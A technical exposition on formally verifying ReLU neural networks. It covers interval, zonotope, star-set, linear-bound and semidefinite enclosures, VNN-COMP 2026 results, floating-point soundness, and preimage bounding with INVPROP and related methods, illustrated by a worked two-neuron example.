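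Like the example, this network has only one hidden layer and one output, and the unsafe set has the same form, y ≥ k/2. Verification is therefore hard in general even for shallow networks. Sälzer and Lange prove that it also stays hard when all weights and biases come from three values (one negative, one positive and zero). The problem can be solved in polynomial time if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit, because that also limits the number of patterns.

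The result concerns the worst case, and practical solvers can often do better. In a mixed-integer linear program, each neuron's state becomes a variable that must be 0 or 1, and a solver can often rule out a large group of patterns at once. The encoding needs lower and upper bounds on the number that enters each neuron, which can be computed whenever the input domain is bounded. With tighter bounds, more neurons can be shown to be always on or always off, and each such neuron halves the number of patterns left to consider.

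## Enclosing the image: intervals, zonotopes, stars and linear bounds

A verifier can prove that a network is safe by showing that an over-approximation E of the exact image f(X) does not intersect the unsafe set U. E can be a single simple shape, so the verifier doesn't have to list regions. A loose E never leads to a false proof, but it can cause false alarms. The engineer then has to compute a tighter enclosure or search for a real violation. For ordinary software, *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* gives the example of Astrée, a tool that over-approximates the behaviour of aircraft programs of up to a few million lines and raises very few false alarms.

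The main enclosure methods for neural networks differ in how much they record about dependencies between neurons. This determines how tight E is and how long it takes to compute.

### Intervals

Interval propagation stores a lower and an upper limit for each neuron and nothing else. Suppose a neuron receives z = w1x1 + … + wnxn + b, and each xi lies between li and ui. To make z as large as possible, take the upper limit of every input with a positive weight and the lower limit of every input with a negative weight:

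largest z = b + Σ max(wi, 0) ui + Σ min(wi, 0) li,

smallest z = b + Σ max(wi, 0) li + Σ min(wi, 0) ui.

ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so it turns the range [l, u] into [max(0, l), max(0, u)]. These ranges become the input ranges for the next layer. The whole computation takes about twice as much work as running the network on one input.

In the example network, x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 both range over [−2, 2], so each neuron outputs a value in [0, 2] and intervals bound y by [0, 4], while the true image is [0, 2]. Each neuron's range is correct on its own, since h1 reaches 2 at (1, 1) and h2 reaches 2 at (1, −1). But both could reach 2 at once only if x1 were 2, which is outside the domain. Intervals lose all dependence between neurons, so here they replace the true set of hidden values, the triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2), with the square around it.

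This error grows from layer to layer, which is known as the wrapping effect. Khalife, Farhood and Garoche (2026), in *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks*, measured it on the ACAS Xu networks by comparing intervals with a slower method that encloses each layer's values in a polytope. In the sixth hidden layer, the slower method gave ranges 62 percent narrower on average. When they added constraints on the sums and differences of pairs of neurons, the ranges were 96 to 98 percent narrower than the intervals, so almost all of the interval width at that depth was error.

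### Zonotopes

A zonotope has a centre c and generators g1, …, gm, and consists of the points

c + α1g1 + … + αmgm, with every αi between −1 and 1.

A zonotope is a star set whose only constraints are that each coefficient lies between −1 and 1, so it is symmetric about its centre. An affine layer maps a zonotope exactly, by multiplying the centre and generators by the weight matrix and adding the bias to the centre. If two neurons depend on the same input, they share that input's coefficient, so the zonotope preserves the dependence between them.

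ReLU is the difficult step. A neuron with l ≥ 0 passes its input through unchanged, and one with u ≤ 0 outputs zero. The remaining neurons, with l negative and u positive, are unstable, and the method has to approximate them. Because ReLU is convex, its graph lies below the straight line that joins its endpoints (l, 0) and (u, u):

ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The graph also lies above the parallel line through the origin, uz/(u − l). The zonotope covers the strip between the two lines by giving the neuron a new coefficient, which moves its output from one line to the other.

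For the range [−2, 2], the lines are z/2 and z/2 + 1. With new coefficients α3 and α4, the two neurons in the example become

h1 = (x1 + x2)/2 + 1/2 + α3/2, h2 = (x1 − x2)/2 + 1/2 + α4/2,

and their sum is y = x1 + 1 + (α3 + α4)/2. The terms in x2 have cancelled, which cannot happen with intervals, and the upper bound falls from 4 to 3. The lower bound is −1, even though a sum of two ReLUs is never negative, because the symmetric strip extends below zero. The method also treats α3 and α4 as independent, although the same two inputs determine both.

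Each unstable neuron adds a generator, so the matrices grow as the set moves through the network. The method solves no optimisation problems, which keeps it fast.

### Approximate star sets

Exact star sets split whenever a neuron can be on or off. The approximate version keeps a single star by adding a new coefficient for the output h of each unstable neuron, with three constraints:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

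These describe a triangle, the smallest convex set that contains the graph of ReLU on [l, u]. Its area is always half that of the zonotope's strip. In the example, the triangles remove the negative outputs and give y a range of [0, 3]. The star keeps both lower limits on each neuron and the dependence on the inputs, but it still treats each neuron's error separately.

This precision requires linear programs. Finding the range of one neuron can take two, one for each end, and the next layer's triangles depend on those ranges. The NNV tool reduces the number of linear programs by first estimating the ranges from the limits on the coefficients.

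*NNV* compares the methods on properties 3 and 4 of the 45 ACAS Xu networks. Exact analysis shows that 42 networks are safe for each property. The times are totals for all 45 networks on four cores:

| Method | Property 3: proved safe | Time (s) | Property 4: proved safe | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zonotopes | 2 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Approximate stars | 29 | 52 | 32 | 19 |
| Exact stars | 42 | 1,371 | 42 | 470 |

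Over six layers, the choice between a strip and a triangle for each neuron determines whether most of the proofs succeed, even though the difference looks small for one neuron.

A verifier can also lose track of how outputs depend on each other when it compares them. Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods*, check whether changing selected pixels could make a classifier mistake a stop sign for a 60 km/h sign. They compute a star set of outputs, reduce it to one interval per class, and accept the result if the lower limit for the right class exceeds the upper limit for the wrong one. This test is sound but stricter than necessary. Suppose the right class had the score y from the example network and the wrong class always had y − 1. The right class would always win, but the test would fail because the star bounds would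 give the overlapping intervals [0, 3] and [−1, 2]. A verifier can avoid this false alarm by adding a final layer that computes the difference between the scores and bounding that difference.

### Linear bounds

Linear relaxation uses the same upper line but does not build a set at each layer. It finds one linear function of the inputs that is never below the output, and another that is never above it. To get the upper one, a verifier

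1. writes the output as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's values;
2. replaces each value with its upper line if its weight is positive, or with a lower line if its weight is negative;
3. replaces the input of each neuron with the affine function that computes it from the layer before;
4. repeats the last two steps until only the network's inputs remain.

The result is largest at a corner of the input box, and the sign of each coefficient shows which corner. In the example,

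y ≤ (x1 + x2)/2 + 1 + (x1 − x2)/2 + 1 = x1 + 2 ≤ 3.

If the unsafe set were {y ≥ 3.2}, this bound would prove that the network is safe, while the interval bound y ≤ 4 would not. Interval propagation substitutes numerical limits at every layer, whereas linear relaxation substitutes them only at the inputs, so terms such as x2 can cancel first. Although the calculation runs from the output to the input, it still encloses the image and does not use the unsafe set.

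ReLU(z) is at least αz for any α between 0 and 1, and the best α depends on the property to be proved. Suppose we want to prove that y is never less than x1. With α = 0 for both neurons, the bound is y ≥ 0, which allows y to fall below x1 by as much as 1. With α = 1, the bound is y ≥ 2x1, which allows the same shortfall at x1 = −1. With α = 1/2, the bound is y ≥ x1, as required. The method α-CROWN searches for good slopes by gradient ascent. A star set keeps both lower limits, h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z, so solving the linear program takes the place of choosing a slope. For a network with one hidden layer, the best slopes and the star give the same bound, by linear programming duality.

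The lines for each unstable neuron depend on l and u, so the verifier must run the procedure for every hidden layer before the output. The work therefore grows faster than the depth. When Khalife and colleagues ran α-CROWN on small networks, it took about 3 seconds with two hidden layers and up to 23 seconds with six, while layer width made little difference. The steps are mostly matrix multiplications, which graphics processors (GPUs) do quickly.

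No choice of slopes can lower the upper bound of 3 in the example. At the input (1, 0), both neurons receive 1 and output 1, but each triangle allows an output of 1.5. Any method that describes each neuron only by its triangle over the whole square must include the case where both neurons output 1.5. A verifier can get below 3 by splitting the problem into smaller parts or by describing ReLU more precisely than the triangle.

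### Splitting until the verdict is certain

Cutting the example's domain at x2 = 0 lowers the interval bound from 4 to 3. In the upper half, x1 + x2 is at most 2 and x1 − x2 is at most 1, and these limits are swapped in the lower half. The linear relaxation bound also improves, from 3 to 8/3. Cutting at x1 = 0 instead leaves the interval bound at 4, because under interval bounds both neurons can still reach 2 in the right half.

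With k equal strips along x2, the interval bound is 2 + 2/k, so twenty strips give 2.1. No number of strips gives exactly 2, so this procedure cannot prove the true statement y ≤ 2. It proves only properties that hold with some margin. The number of parts also grows quickly with the number of inputs. Halving every input range once gives 32 boxes for the five inputs of ACAS Xu, and 2³⁰⁷² for a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels.

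Splitting a neuron into its on and off cases avoids both problems, because the neuron is linear in each case. In the example, the verifier could split the first neuron. If that neuron is off, y = h2 ≤ (x1 − x2)/2 + 1, which is at most 2. If it is on, the relaxation of the second neuron still gives only y ≤ 3, so the verifier splits that neuron too. Then y = 2x1 ≤ 2 if both neurons are on, and y = x1 + x2 ≤ 2 if only the first is on. This proves the exact bound, y ≤ 2, with three cases instead of the four in the full list of regions.

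This procedure, called branch and bound, turns an incomplete method into a complete one, because there are finitely many neurons and, once none is unstable, a linear program gives an exact answer. In the worst case, the verifier lists every region, as in exact computation. Usually it settles many cases early, and each settled case covers every pattern of the neurons not split in that case. A verifier can also use a case's defining condition without solving a linear program. If the case assumes z ≥ 0, adding βz with β ≥ 0 to an upper bound keeps the bound valid, and a well-chosen β makes it tighter.

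The difficulty of verification depends more directly on the number of unstable neurons than on the function the network computes. Relusplitter, a program by Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen, makes a property harder to verify by rewriting the network so that stable neurons become unstable while every output stays the same.

### Verifiers in the 2026 competition

The annual VNN-COMP competition runs verifiers on common problems with a time limit for each. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report on thirteen tools. The regular track had 24 groups of problems, or benchmarks, with 3,373 problems in total. The best tool on each benchmark received 100 points and the others a proportional score, so the maximum was 2,400. These are some of the results:

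| Place | Tool | Main method | Score | Proved safe | Violations found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | Linear bounds with splitting | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 |
| 2 | Vibecheck | Linear bounds, zonotopes and stars with splitting | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 |
| 3 | PyRAT | Zonotopes with splitting | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | Bounds with a search that learns from failed cases | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 |
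| 5 | NNV | Stars | 1,149.5 | 1,028 | 963 |
| 6 | CORA | Zonotopes with splitting | 1,055.5 | 878 | 898 |
| 9 | SuperSimple | Linear bounds without splitting | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 |

The scores also depend on how many benchmarks each tool supports. CORA, for example, entered fewer benchmarks than the leading tools did. Stanley Bak and Doug Wehbe built Vibecheck, which came second, in two months with the AI coding agent Claude Code.

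The ACAS Xu results show how much splitting contributes. Of the 186 problems, 139 were safe, and SuperSimple proved 54 of these with linear bounds alone. α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT solved all 186 within the limit of 116 seconds per problem. When Guy Katz and his colleagues introduced these problems, some took days or never finished. CORA proved 137 of the safe ones, whereas zonotopes without splitting had proved almost none in the experiments with NNV. The CORA and NNV tests used different hardware and implementations, but splitting probably accounts for most of the difference.

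Network size does not predict difficulty well. The competition's networks ranged from about a hundred parameters to 138 million. An ACAS Xu network has about 13,000. One benchmark joins an image generator to a second network that estimates distances from the generated images. These networks have between 500,000 and 68 million parameters but only five varying inputs, and the two leading tools solved 20 of the 21 problems. On image classifiers with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters and 3,072 inputs, α,β-CROWN solved 160 of 200 problems. SuperSimple proved none of the 200 safe, but the benchmark's designers had already removed every problem that a basic version of linear bounds could solve.

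Networks trained to be easy to verify can still be hard to verify. Konstantin Kaulen trained six image classifiers in this way and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each. About 5 percent of the 60,000 runs timed out after 1,000 seconds. He then chose 60 problems of varying difficulty for the competition, including 18 that had timed out, and the best tool solved 38 of the 60.

### Quadratic constraints and semidefinite programs

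Another way to improve on the bound of 3 is to describe ReLU with quadratic inequalities. The output h of a ReLU with input z satisfies

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h(z − h) ≥ 0.

Together these constraints are exact, because they allow only h = max(0, z). A verifier can add multiples of such inequalities for different neurons to obtain bounds that linear relaxation does not give.

In the example, adding the third inequality for both neurons gives h1² + h2² ≤ h1(x1 + x2) + h2(x1 − x2). Writing d for h1 − h2 and rearranging, this becomes

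(y − x1)² + (d − x2)² ≤ x1² + x2².

The right-hand side is at most 2 on the square, so y ≤ x1 + √2 ≤ 1 + √2, or about 2.41. This bound is well below 3 and required no splitting.

Finding the best multiples means solving a semidefinite program, which optimises a linear function while requiring a matrix to have no negative eigenvalues. The matrix has about one row for each input and hidden neuron, so the computation soon becomes slow as the network grows. Constraints on pairs of neurons tighten the bound further. In the example, neither h1 − z1 nor h2 − z2 can be negative, so (h1 − z1)(h2 − z2) ≥ 0, and adding this constraint brings the bound below 2.41. Khalife and colleagues apply such constraints to blocks of up to ten neurons to keep the program manageable.

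They compared several methods on the inputs of ACAS Xu property 1, without splitting. The widths below are averages over the networks for the range of the first output, the score for "clear of conflict":

| Method | Width | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| Zonotopes (CORA) | 5,241.5 | 0.16 s per network |
| Linear bounds (α-CROWN) | 373.3 | 3.1 s per network |
| Approximate stars (NNV) | 332.0 | 5.9 s per network |
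| Quadratic constraints on single neurons | 182.2 | 8.3 s per bound |
| The same, with blocks of neurons | 128.2 | 239 s per bound |
| The same, with tighter ranges for hidden neurons | 93.1 | 258 s per bound, plus the time to find the ranges |

A network with five outputs needs ten bounds, so the tightest enclosure takes more than 43 minutes of solver time. Linear bounds with splitting are much faster for yes-or-no questions about these networks. The ranges that take longer to compute can still help other verifiers. When Khalife and colleagues gave them to α-CROWN, its output ranges became about a third narrower.

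The same approach works for smooth activation functions such as tanh, which have no linear regions. On networks with random weights, approximate stars gave ranges 36 to 104 percent wider than the quadratic method did, and zonotopes 10 to 36 percent wider. Linear bounds were sometimes tighter than the quadratic method, by up to 25 percent on narrow networks, but looser on the widest ones. On a network with six layers of 64 neurons and 40 inputs, the quadratic method took 378 seconds, compared with about 22 for linear bounds on a GPU.

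*(DNN)^2* (Rosen, 2026) uses a stronger relaxation that also requires certain matrix entries to be non-negative. It gives consistently tighter bounds than the standard semidefinite method and often matches the exact value. Ordinary solvers can't handle it at practical sizes, so Rosen represents the large matrix by a smaller factor. The smaller problem is no longer convex, so a solver may stop before reaching the true maximum and return a value too low to be an upper bound. A second computation therefore tries to certify that the solution is globally optimal, and the bound is proved only if it succeeds.

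### Rounding errors

The proofs so far treat the network as a function on real numbers. A computer runs it in floating-point arithmetic, which stores a limited number of digits and rounds after each operation. Consider the network

y = ReLU(x + 16,777,216) − 16,777,216

for x between 0.5 and 1. Over the real numbers y = x, so a verifier can correctly prove that y ≥ 0.5. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, the next number that the computer can store after 16,777,216 is 16,777,218. The sum rounds back down to 16,777,216, and the output is 0 for every input in the range. The proof is valid for the mathematical function and false for the program.

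In 2021, Dániel Zombori and colleagues exploited this gap by using very large weights to build networks that misled MIPVerify, a complete verifier based on mixed-integer programming. Around the same time, Kai Jia and Martin Rinard showed how to search for inputs that violate a robustness claim a complete verifier has accepted, even in networks without specially built weights. Completeness does not prevent these failures, because a method that is complete over the real numbers analyzes a slightly different function from the one that runs.

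The verifier's own calculations can also introduce errors. If it rounds an upper bound down, the enclosure may no longer contain the image. The standard remedy is outward rounding, which rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so the enclosure is slightly larger but still valid. PyRAT's developers claim that it is sound for floating-point arithmetic on CPUs, but do not extend the claim to GPUs. Khalife and colleagues leave the handling of floating-point errors in their verification step to future work. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* accepts tools that are sound only over the real numbers if they state this limitation, but requires floating-point soundness for safety-critical software.

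Rounding also makes it harder to judge whether a violation is real. Earlier VNN-COMP contests accepted a counterexample if it met the constraints to within a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues point out that this changes the problem, so that one tool could correctly prove a property while another received credit for a counterexample to it. In 2026, the organisers ran each submitted input through a fixed version of the same software. The input had to satisfy its constraints exactly. If the output missed its constraint by at most 0.0001, the tool still received full points, but the organisers did not use the result to mark another tool's proof as wrong. This check also uses floating-point arithmetic, so a result very close to the boundary may depend on the software version.

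False proofs are harder to detect than false violations, because an incorrect "safe" verdict is discovered only if someone finds a counterexample. Two of the competition's benchmarks address this. One contains problems with hidden violations that standard searches are unlikely to find. The other turns 100 logical formulas with known answers into networks, using the same kind of construction as the proof that verification is NP-complete. The team behind another tool, ACT, runs the network on sample inputs and checks that each value falls inside the computed bounds. A value outside them reveals an error in the verifier, but passing the test does not prove that the bounds are valid. The organisers eventually want to require every "safe" verdict to include a proof that a separate program could check.

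## Enclosing the preimage: carrying output constraints back to the input

To enclose a preimage, an analyst starts from a condition on the outputs and bounds the inputs that meet it. Suppose the output set is {y : Hy + d ≤ 0}, a list of linear inequalities with matrix H and vector d. The example's unsafe set, y ≥ 1.5, has this form with H = −1 and d = 1.5. Now choose a direction c, a vector with one entry for each input, and consider the problem

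minimise cᵀx over all x in D with Hf(x) + d ≤ 0.

If m is the minimum of cᵀx over the preimage, the half-space cᵀx ≥ m contains the preimage. Any number below m gives a larger half-space that also contains it, so a verifier can use a lower bound on m instead of the exact minimum.

The direction c = (1, 0) gives a lower limit on x1, and c = (−1, 0) gives an upper limit. Two directions for each input produce a box, and further directions trim its corners. The intersection over all directions is the convex hull of the preimage, the smallest convex set that contains it. In the example, the smallest x1 in the preimage is 0.5, and the hull is the box [0.5, 1] × [−1, 1]. Only c = (1, 0) is needed, because the other three sides are edges of the domain.

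*Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages* (Kotha, Brix and colleagues, 2023) introduced INVPROP, short for inverse propagation, an algorithm for computing these half-spaces. It adds output constraints to the linear bounds that forward verifiers use, so it runs on GPUs and needs no linear programming solver.

### Why the domain alone gives loose bounds

Linear bounds are tight when few neurons are unstable and their ranges are narrow. In a robustness check, the input set is a small box around one image, so the ranges are narrow. In a preimage computation, the input can lie anywhere in D. As a result, many neurons can be either on or off, and their ReLU triangles are wide. The output constraint could narrow the ranges, but ordinary bound propagation computes each neuron's range only from the layers before it.

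Kotha and colleagues illustrate how much this loses with the network y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(x + 1), where x lies between −2 and 2 and the output must lie between 1 and 1.02. The first neuron receives x, which the input constraint limits to [−2, 2]. The layers after it imply only that two non-negative numbers add up to at most 1.02, so x ≤ 1.02. Combining these bounds gives [−2, 1.02].

The true range of x is [0, 0.01]. If x were negative, the first neuron would be off and the second would output less than 1, which violates the output constraint. For x ≥ 0 the output is 2x + 1, so x is at most 0.01. This range is about 300 times narrower than [−2, 1.02], and finding it requires using the constraints on both sides of the neuron at once.

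### From an exact program to a multiplier

The minimisation can be written exactly as a mixed-integer linear program with the output inequalities as extra constraints, but solving it can take exponential time. Replacing each ReLU with its triangle relaxation turns the program into a linear one whose minimum is a valid lower bound. But a verifier would have to repeatedly solve two such linear programs for every neuron, which is too slow for networks of useful size.

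INVPROP instead works with the Lagrangian dual of the linear program. It drops the output constraint and adds a term to the objective that penalises breaking it:

cᵀx + γᵀ(Hf(x) + d), with every entry of γ at least 0.

For an input in the preimage, Hf(x) + d has no positive entries, so the added term is zero or negative and the expression is at most cᵀx. Its minimum over all of D is therefore no greater than the minimum we want, whatever the value of γ. Since the only remaining constraint is x ∈ D, standard linear relaxation can bound the expression. Kotha and colleagues point out that this amounts to forward verification of a slightly larger network, with an extra connection straight from the input to the output.

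In the example the expression is x1 + γ(1.5 − y). On the whole square, linear relaxation gives y ≤ x1 + 2, so the expression is at least

(1 − γ)x1 − 0.5γ.

With γ = 0 this is x1, whose minimum is −1, the edge of the domain. With γ = 1 the x1 terms cancel and the bound is −0.5. With γ = 2 the bound falls to −2. The best choice is γ = 1, which proves that every unsafe input has x1 ≥ −0.5.

For a deeper network, the calculation moves back one layer at a time. First the verifier absorbs H and d into the last layer's weights and biases, and sets ν = −γ there. At each hidden layer it multiplies ν by the transpose of the next layer's weight matrix, then adjusts the entry for each neuron:

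- if the neuron is always on, the entry stays as it is;
- if the neuron is always off, the entry becomes 0;
- if the neuron is unstable, with range [l, u], a positive entry is multiplied by u/(u − l) and a negative one by a slope α between 0 and 1.

At the input, the coefficients are c − W1ᵀν, where W1 is the first weight matrix. The bound uses the lower limit of each input with a positive coefficient and the upper limit of each input with a negative one. Adding the constants from the biases and the upper lines completes the bound. In the example, the two coefficients are 1 − γ and 0, as above.

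Every allowed choice of α and γ gives a valid bound, so the verifier can use gradient ascent on them to tighten the bound, stopping at any time. The best choice gives a bound equal to the minimum of the linear program. Setting γ = 0 recovers ordinary bound propagation.

### Tightening every layer repeatedly

The bound x1 ≥ −0.5 is loose, since the true limit is 0.5, but it can be used to compute a tighter one. On the smaller box [−0.5, 1] × [−1, 1], each neuron's input lies in [−1.5, 2] instead of [−2, 2]. The ReLU triangles shrink, the linear bound becomes y ≤ (8x1 + 12)/7, and y ≥ 1.5 now requires x1 ≥ −0.1875. Repeating the calculation raises the lower limit to about 0.01, then 0.13, then 0.21. In general, a lower limit of a leads to a new limit of 0.125 + 0.625a, and the sequence converges to 1/3.

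INVPROP narrows the neurons' ranges directly by applying the multiplier bound to each neuron's input. It starts at the last hidden layer, works back to the network's inputs, and then repeats the pass. In the example, this gives the same ranges as recomputing them on the smaller box. In a deeper network, direct bounds can rule out hidden values that a box of inputs would still allow.

A forward verifier needs only one sweep from the first layer to the last, because each range depends only on earlier ones. With an output constraint, an early layer's range also depends on the triangles of later layers, which depend on those layers' ranges, which in turn depend on the early layer's range, so repeated passes can tighten the ranges further. On a ten-step control problem, Kotha and colleagues found that repeated tightening reduced the total width of the ranges in one hidden layer by two orders of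 magnitude and the volume of the final enclosure by four.

Each of these bounds takes a lot of computation, because bounding any layer under an output constraint requires the verifier to propagate linear functions from the output back to the input, through the whole network. A network with L layers therefore needs about L passes through L layers in each round, so the work grows with the square of the depth. Zhang and colleagues regard this as the main obstacle to using INVPROP on deep networks.

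Kotha and colleagues contrast this with the linear growth of forward verification. The comparison assumes that the forward verifier does not keep tightening its hidden ranges. Zhou, Chavez and colleagues (2025) note in *Clip-and-Verify* that existing forward verifiers usually compute these ranges once and then optimise only the final layer, because updating them all would take too long. INVPROP can similarly limit its computation by applying output constraints only to layers near the output. The hidden ranges also do not depend on c, so once the verifier has tightened them, it can find half-spaces in many directions with little extra computation.

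### Why a convex enclosure needs splitting

The bound in the example stops improving at x1 ≥ 1/3 because of the triangle relaxation. At the input (1/3, 0), both neurons receive 1/3, and their triangles allow each to output 0.75, for a total of exactly 1.5, although the true total is 2/3. The mixed-integer program would give the true limit of 0.5, but the resulting box would still have area 1, while the preimage has area 0.5625. The gap between 1/3 and 0.5 comes from the relaxation, and the extra area comes from enclosing a non-convex set in a convex one.

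Splitting the input domain reduces both. Suppose the verifier cuts the square at x2 = 0 and treats the upper half separately. The successive lower limits on x1 are now about −0.17, 0.25, 0.41 and 0.47, and converge to 0.5. From the third round on, the first neuron is always on and needs no triangle. With another direction, c = (5, 1), the verifier also obtains 5x1 + x2 ≥ 3.5 in the limit, which excludes the harmless input (0.5, 0). The lower half gives the mirror image. Together the two pieces have an area of 0.8, which is smaller than the area of any single convex enclosure.

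The coverage ratio divides the volume of an approximation by that of the true preimage, so for an enclosure it is at least 1, and lower is better. These are the values for the example:

| Enclosure in the example | Area | Coverage ratio |
|---|---|---|
| One pass, x1 ≥ −0.5 | 3 | 5.33 |
| Repeated tightening, x1 ≥ 1/3 | 1.33 | 2.37 |
| Convex hull, x1 ≥ 0.5 | 1 | 1.78 |
| Two halves, each with repeated tightening | 0.8 | 1.42 |

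More cuts would bring the ratio closer to 1. Kotha and colleagues split the inputs because this helped most in their experiments, but they acknowledge that this may not scale to networks with many inputs. The choice of directions may not scale either. Forty half-planes can follow a curved boundary closely in two dimensions, but in hundreds of dimensions a box is often the only practical shape.

### Results on control and out-of-distribution detection

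The 2023 experiments began with a double integrator, a standard test system whose state is a position and a velocity. At each step, the system adds the velocity to the position, and a controller's output u adds u/2 to the position and u to the velocity. An obstacle covered positions between 4.5 and 5 and velocities within 0.25 of zero. The task was to enclose the states from which the controller drives the system into the obstacle in one to ten steps.

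Kotha and colleagues wrote the controller and the equations of motion as one ReLU network and chained ten copies, which gave 21 layers after merging adjacent linear ones. They enclosed the preimage using 40 directions, 9 degrees apart. For each additional step, they reused the hidden ranges from the shorter chain and optimised the new ones against the obstacle itself, because using the previous step's enclosure as the target would have let errors accumulate.

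The comparison method was ReBReach-LP, a backward method for control loops that does not use the output constraint to narrow the hidden ranges. The second test in the table uses a classifier that should recognise unfamiliar inputs.

| Test | Method | Input splitting | Coverage ratio | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double integrator, ten steps | ReBReach-LP | yes | 4,021 | 42.9 |
| Double integrator, ten steps | INVPROP | no | 1.46 | 17.9 |
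| Unfamiliar inputs | Mixed-integer program | no | 1.47 | 1,562 |
| Unfamiliar inputs | INVPROP | no | 4.39 | 3.8 |
| Unfamiliar inputs | INVPROP | four parts | 1.14 | 12.0 |

Kotha and colleagues estimated the volumes from a million random samples, so the ratios are approximate, but sampling error cannot explain a more than 2,500-fold difference. They left out DRIP, a later improvement on ReBReach-LP, because its implementation was numerically unstable over ten steps. In preliminary tests, INVPROP's bounds were also tighter than DRIP's.

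They also tested a simplified quadrotor with three position and three velocity coordinates, and enclosed the positions from which it could hit an obstacle one step later. ReBReach-LP produced a box of volume 64 in 12 seconds. Dividing the target into 15,625 parts reduced the volume to 0.064 but took 662 seconds. INVPROP reached 0.0000249 in 214 seconds without splitting. The paper's text says this is 257 times tighter and 3.29 times faster than the best earlier result, but the figures in its table give about 2,570 times and 3.1 times. One of the two volume comparisons is probably off by a factor of ten, but INVPROP is much tighter and faster in either case.

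The test on unfamiliar inputs used a classifier trained on two clusters of points in the plane. Besides a score for each cluster, the network had a third output for unfamiliar inputs, trained on random points far from both clusters. The analysis enclosed every input that the network assigns to one of the clusters with at least 90 percent confidence. If the enclosure stays close to the clusters, the network cannot assign a distant input to one of them with that much confidence.

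The condition compares the larger of two scores with the third, and a maximum is not linear. Kotha and colleagues therefore rewrote max(y0, y1) as ReLU(y0 − y1) + y1 and added this as an extra layer, which made the output constraint linear.

The results show both gaps from the worked example. With one convex set, the slow exact program gave a much tighter enclosure than INVPROP, 1.47 against 4.39. But the preimage is not convex, so even this enclosure was looser than INVPROP's union of four convex sets, which took less than a hundredth of the time to compute. However, the network had only two inputs, and a splitting method would need far more parts than these four quadrants for image inputs.

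### Proving robustness by contradiction

Output constraints can also strengthen ordinary safety proofs. The verifier assumes that the output is unsafe, uses this as the output constraint, and tightens the ranges as before. If a lower limit rises above the corresponding upper limit, no input produces an unsafe output, so the network is safe.

In the example, the input set [−1, 0.4] × [−1, 1] is safe, but linear relaxation alone gives y ≤ 1.98, which does not rule out y ≥ 1.5. Assuming y ≥ 1.5 gives x1 ≥ −0.18, and repeating the calculation on each smaller box raises the lower bound to 0.20, 0.38 and then 0.46. Since x1 is at most 0.4 on this input set, the assumption is false, which proves safety in four rounds without any splitting.

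Pengfei Yang and colleagues had used this idea in 2021 in a tool called DeepSRGR, which relied on a linear programming solver. Kotha and colleagues added INVPROP to α,β-CROWN and ran that verifier with and without it on DeepSRGR's own benchmark of four digit classifiers, with 50 images for each. They took the DeepSRGR results from the 2021 paper. The table gives the number of images for which each method proved robustness, and the average time:

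| Network | DeepSRGR | α,β-CROWN | α,β-CROWN with INVPROP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 layers of 100 | 35 (781 s) | 45 (7.4 s) | 45 (6.4 s) |
| 6 layers of 100 | 31 (1,689 s) | 38 (6.7 s) | 39 (8.7 s) |
| 6 layers of 200 | 31 (6,178 s) | 29 (5.4 s) | 30 (1.0 s) |
| 9 layers of 200 | 36 (8,960 s) | 37 (3.2 s) | 40 (1.9 s) |

With output constraints, α,β-CROWN proved five more of the 200 instances, a modest gain compared with the results on preimages. The input sets here are small boxes around single images, so the hidden ranges are already fairly narrow, and α,β-CROWN also splits neurons.

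The largest test used an object detector from the YOLO family, with 167,000 neurons and 8,112 input values. α,β-CROWN solved 348 of the 464 problems within four seconds each without tightening any hidden ranges, and Kotha and colleagues set these aside. It solved 48 of the 116 harder ones within five minutes. Adding output constraints on the last two hidden layers let it solve six more and made it faster on almost all the others it could solve, but more than half of the hard problems still timed out.

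This benchmark suited the method because a violation had to satisfy several output conditions at once, which is a strong constraint. In many robustness problems, each wrong label gives only one inequality.

### Cheaper ways to use output constraints

Since 2023, researchers have mostly tried to obtain similar benefits without a full pass for every neuron. Koller, Ladner and Althoff (2025), in *Out of the Shadows*, do this with zonotopes. A zonotope describes inputs and outputs with the same coefficients, so a condition on the outputs is also a condition on the inputs. For the example, the zonotope calculation gave

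y = x1 + 1 + (α3 + α4)/2,

where α3 and α4 lie between −1 and 1. If y ≥ 1.5, then x1 is at least 0.5 − (α3 + α4)/2, which is never below −0.5. This is the limit that INVPROP finds in its first pass, and here it takes no optimisation at all. The method then encloses the outputs of the reduced input set and repeats.

Koller and colleagues combined eight such rounds with splitting and tested the method with and without the output constraints. Using the constraints reduced the average number of subproblems by 60 percent on ACAS Xu and by 65 percent on a benchmark of sentence classifiers. It also raised the share of sentence-classifier problems solved from 81 to 89 percent. On ACAS Xu, the share stayed at 99.5 percent, but the longest run took 15 seconds instead of 33, even though each round of splitting was slower.

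Clip-and-Verify, a method by Zhou and colleagues, reuses the linear bounds that α,β-CROWN already computes. Suppose the verifier has shown that y ≤ x1 + 2 in the example. Every input with x1 < −0.5 is then provably safe, so Clip-and-Verify removes that part of the box and only the rest needs further work. Ordinary splitting would use the bound only to check whether the whole box is safe, then discard it.

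Clip-and-Verify has two versions. Relaxed clipping shrinks the input box with a closed-form formula and evaluates the hidden neurons' stored linear bounds on the smaller box. On one network with three hidden layers, this took 0.3 seconds per subproblem, while recomputing the bounds from scratch took 10 seconds. Complete clipping minimises each selected neuron's linear bound over the part of the box that satisfies the constraints. With one constraint, the dual problem has a single multiplier and a piecewise linear objective, so sorting the points where its slope changes gives the exact optimum. With several constraints, the method adjusts one multiplier at a time.

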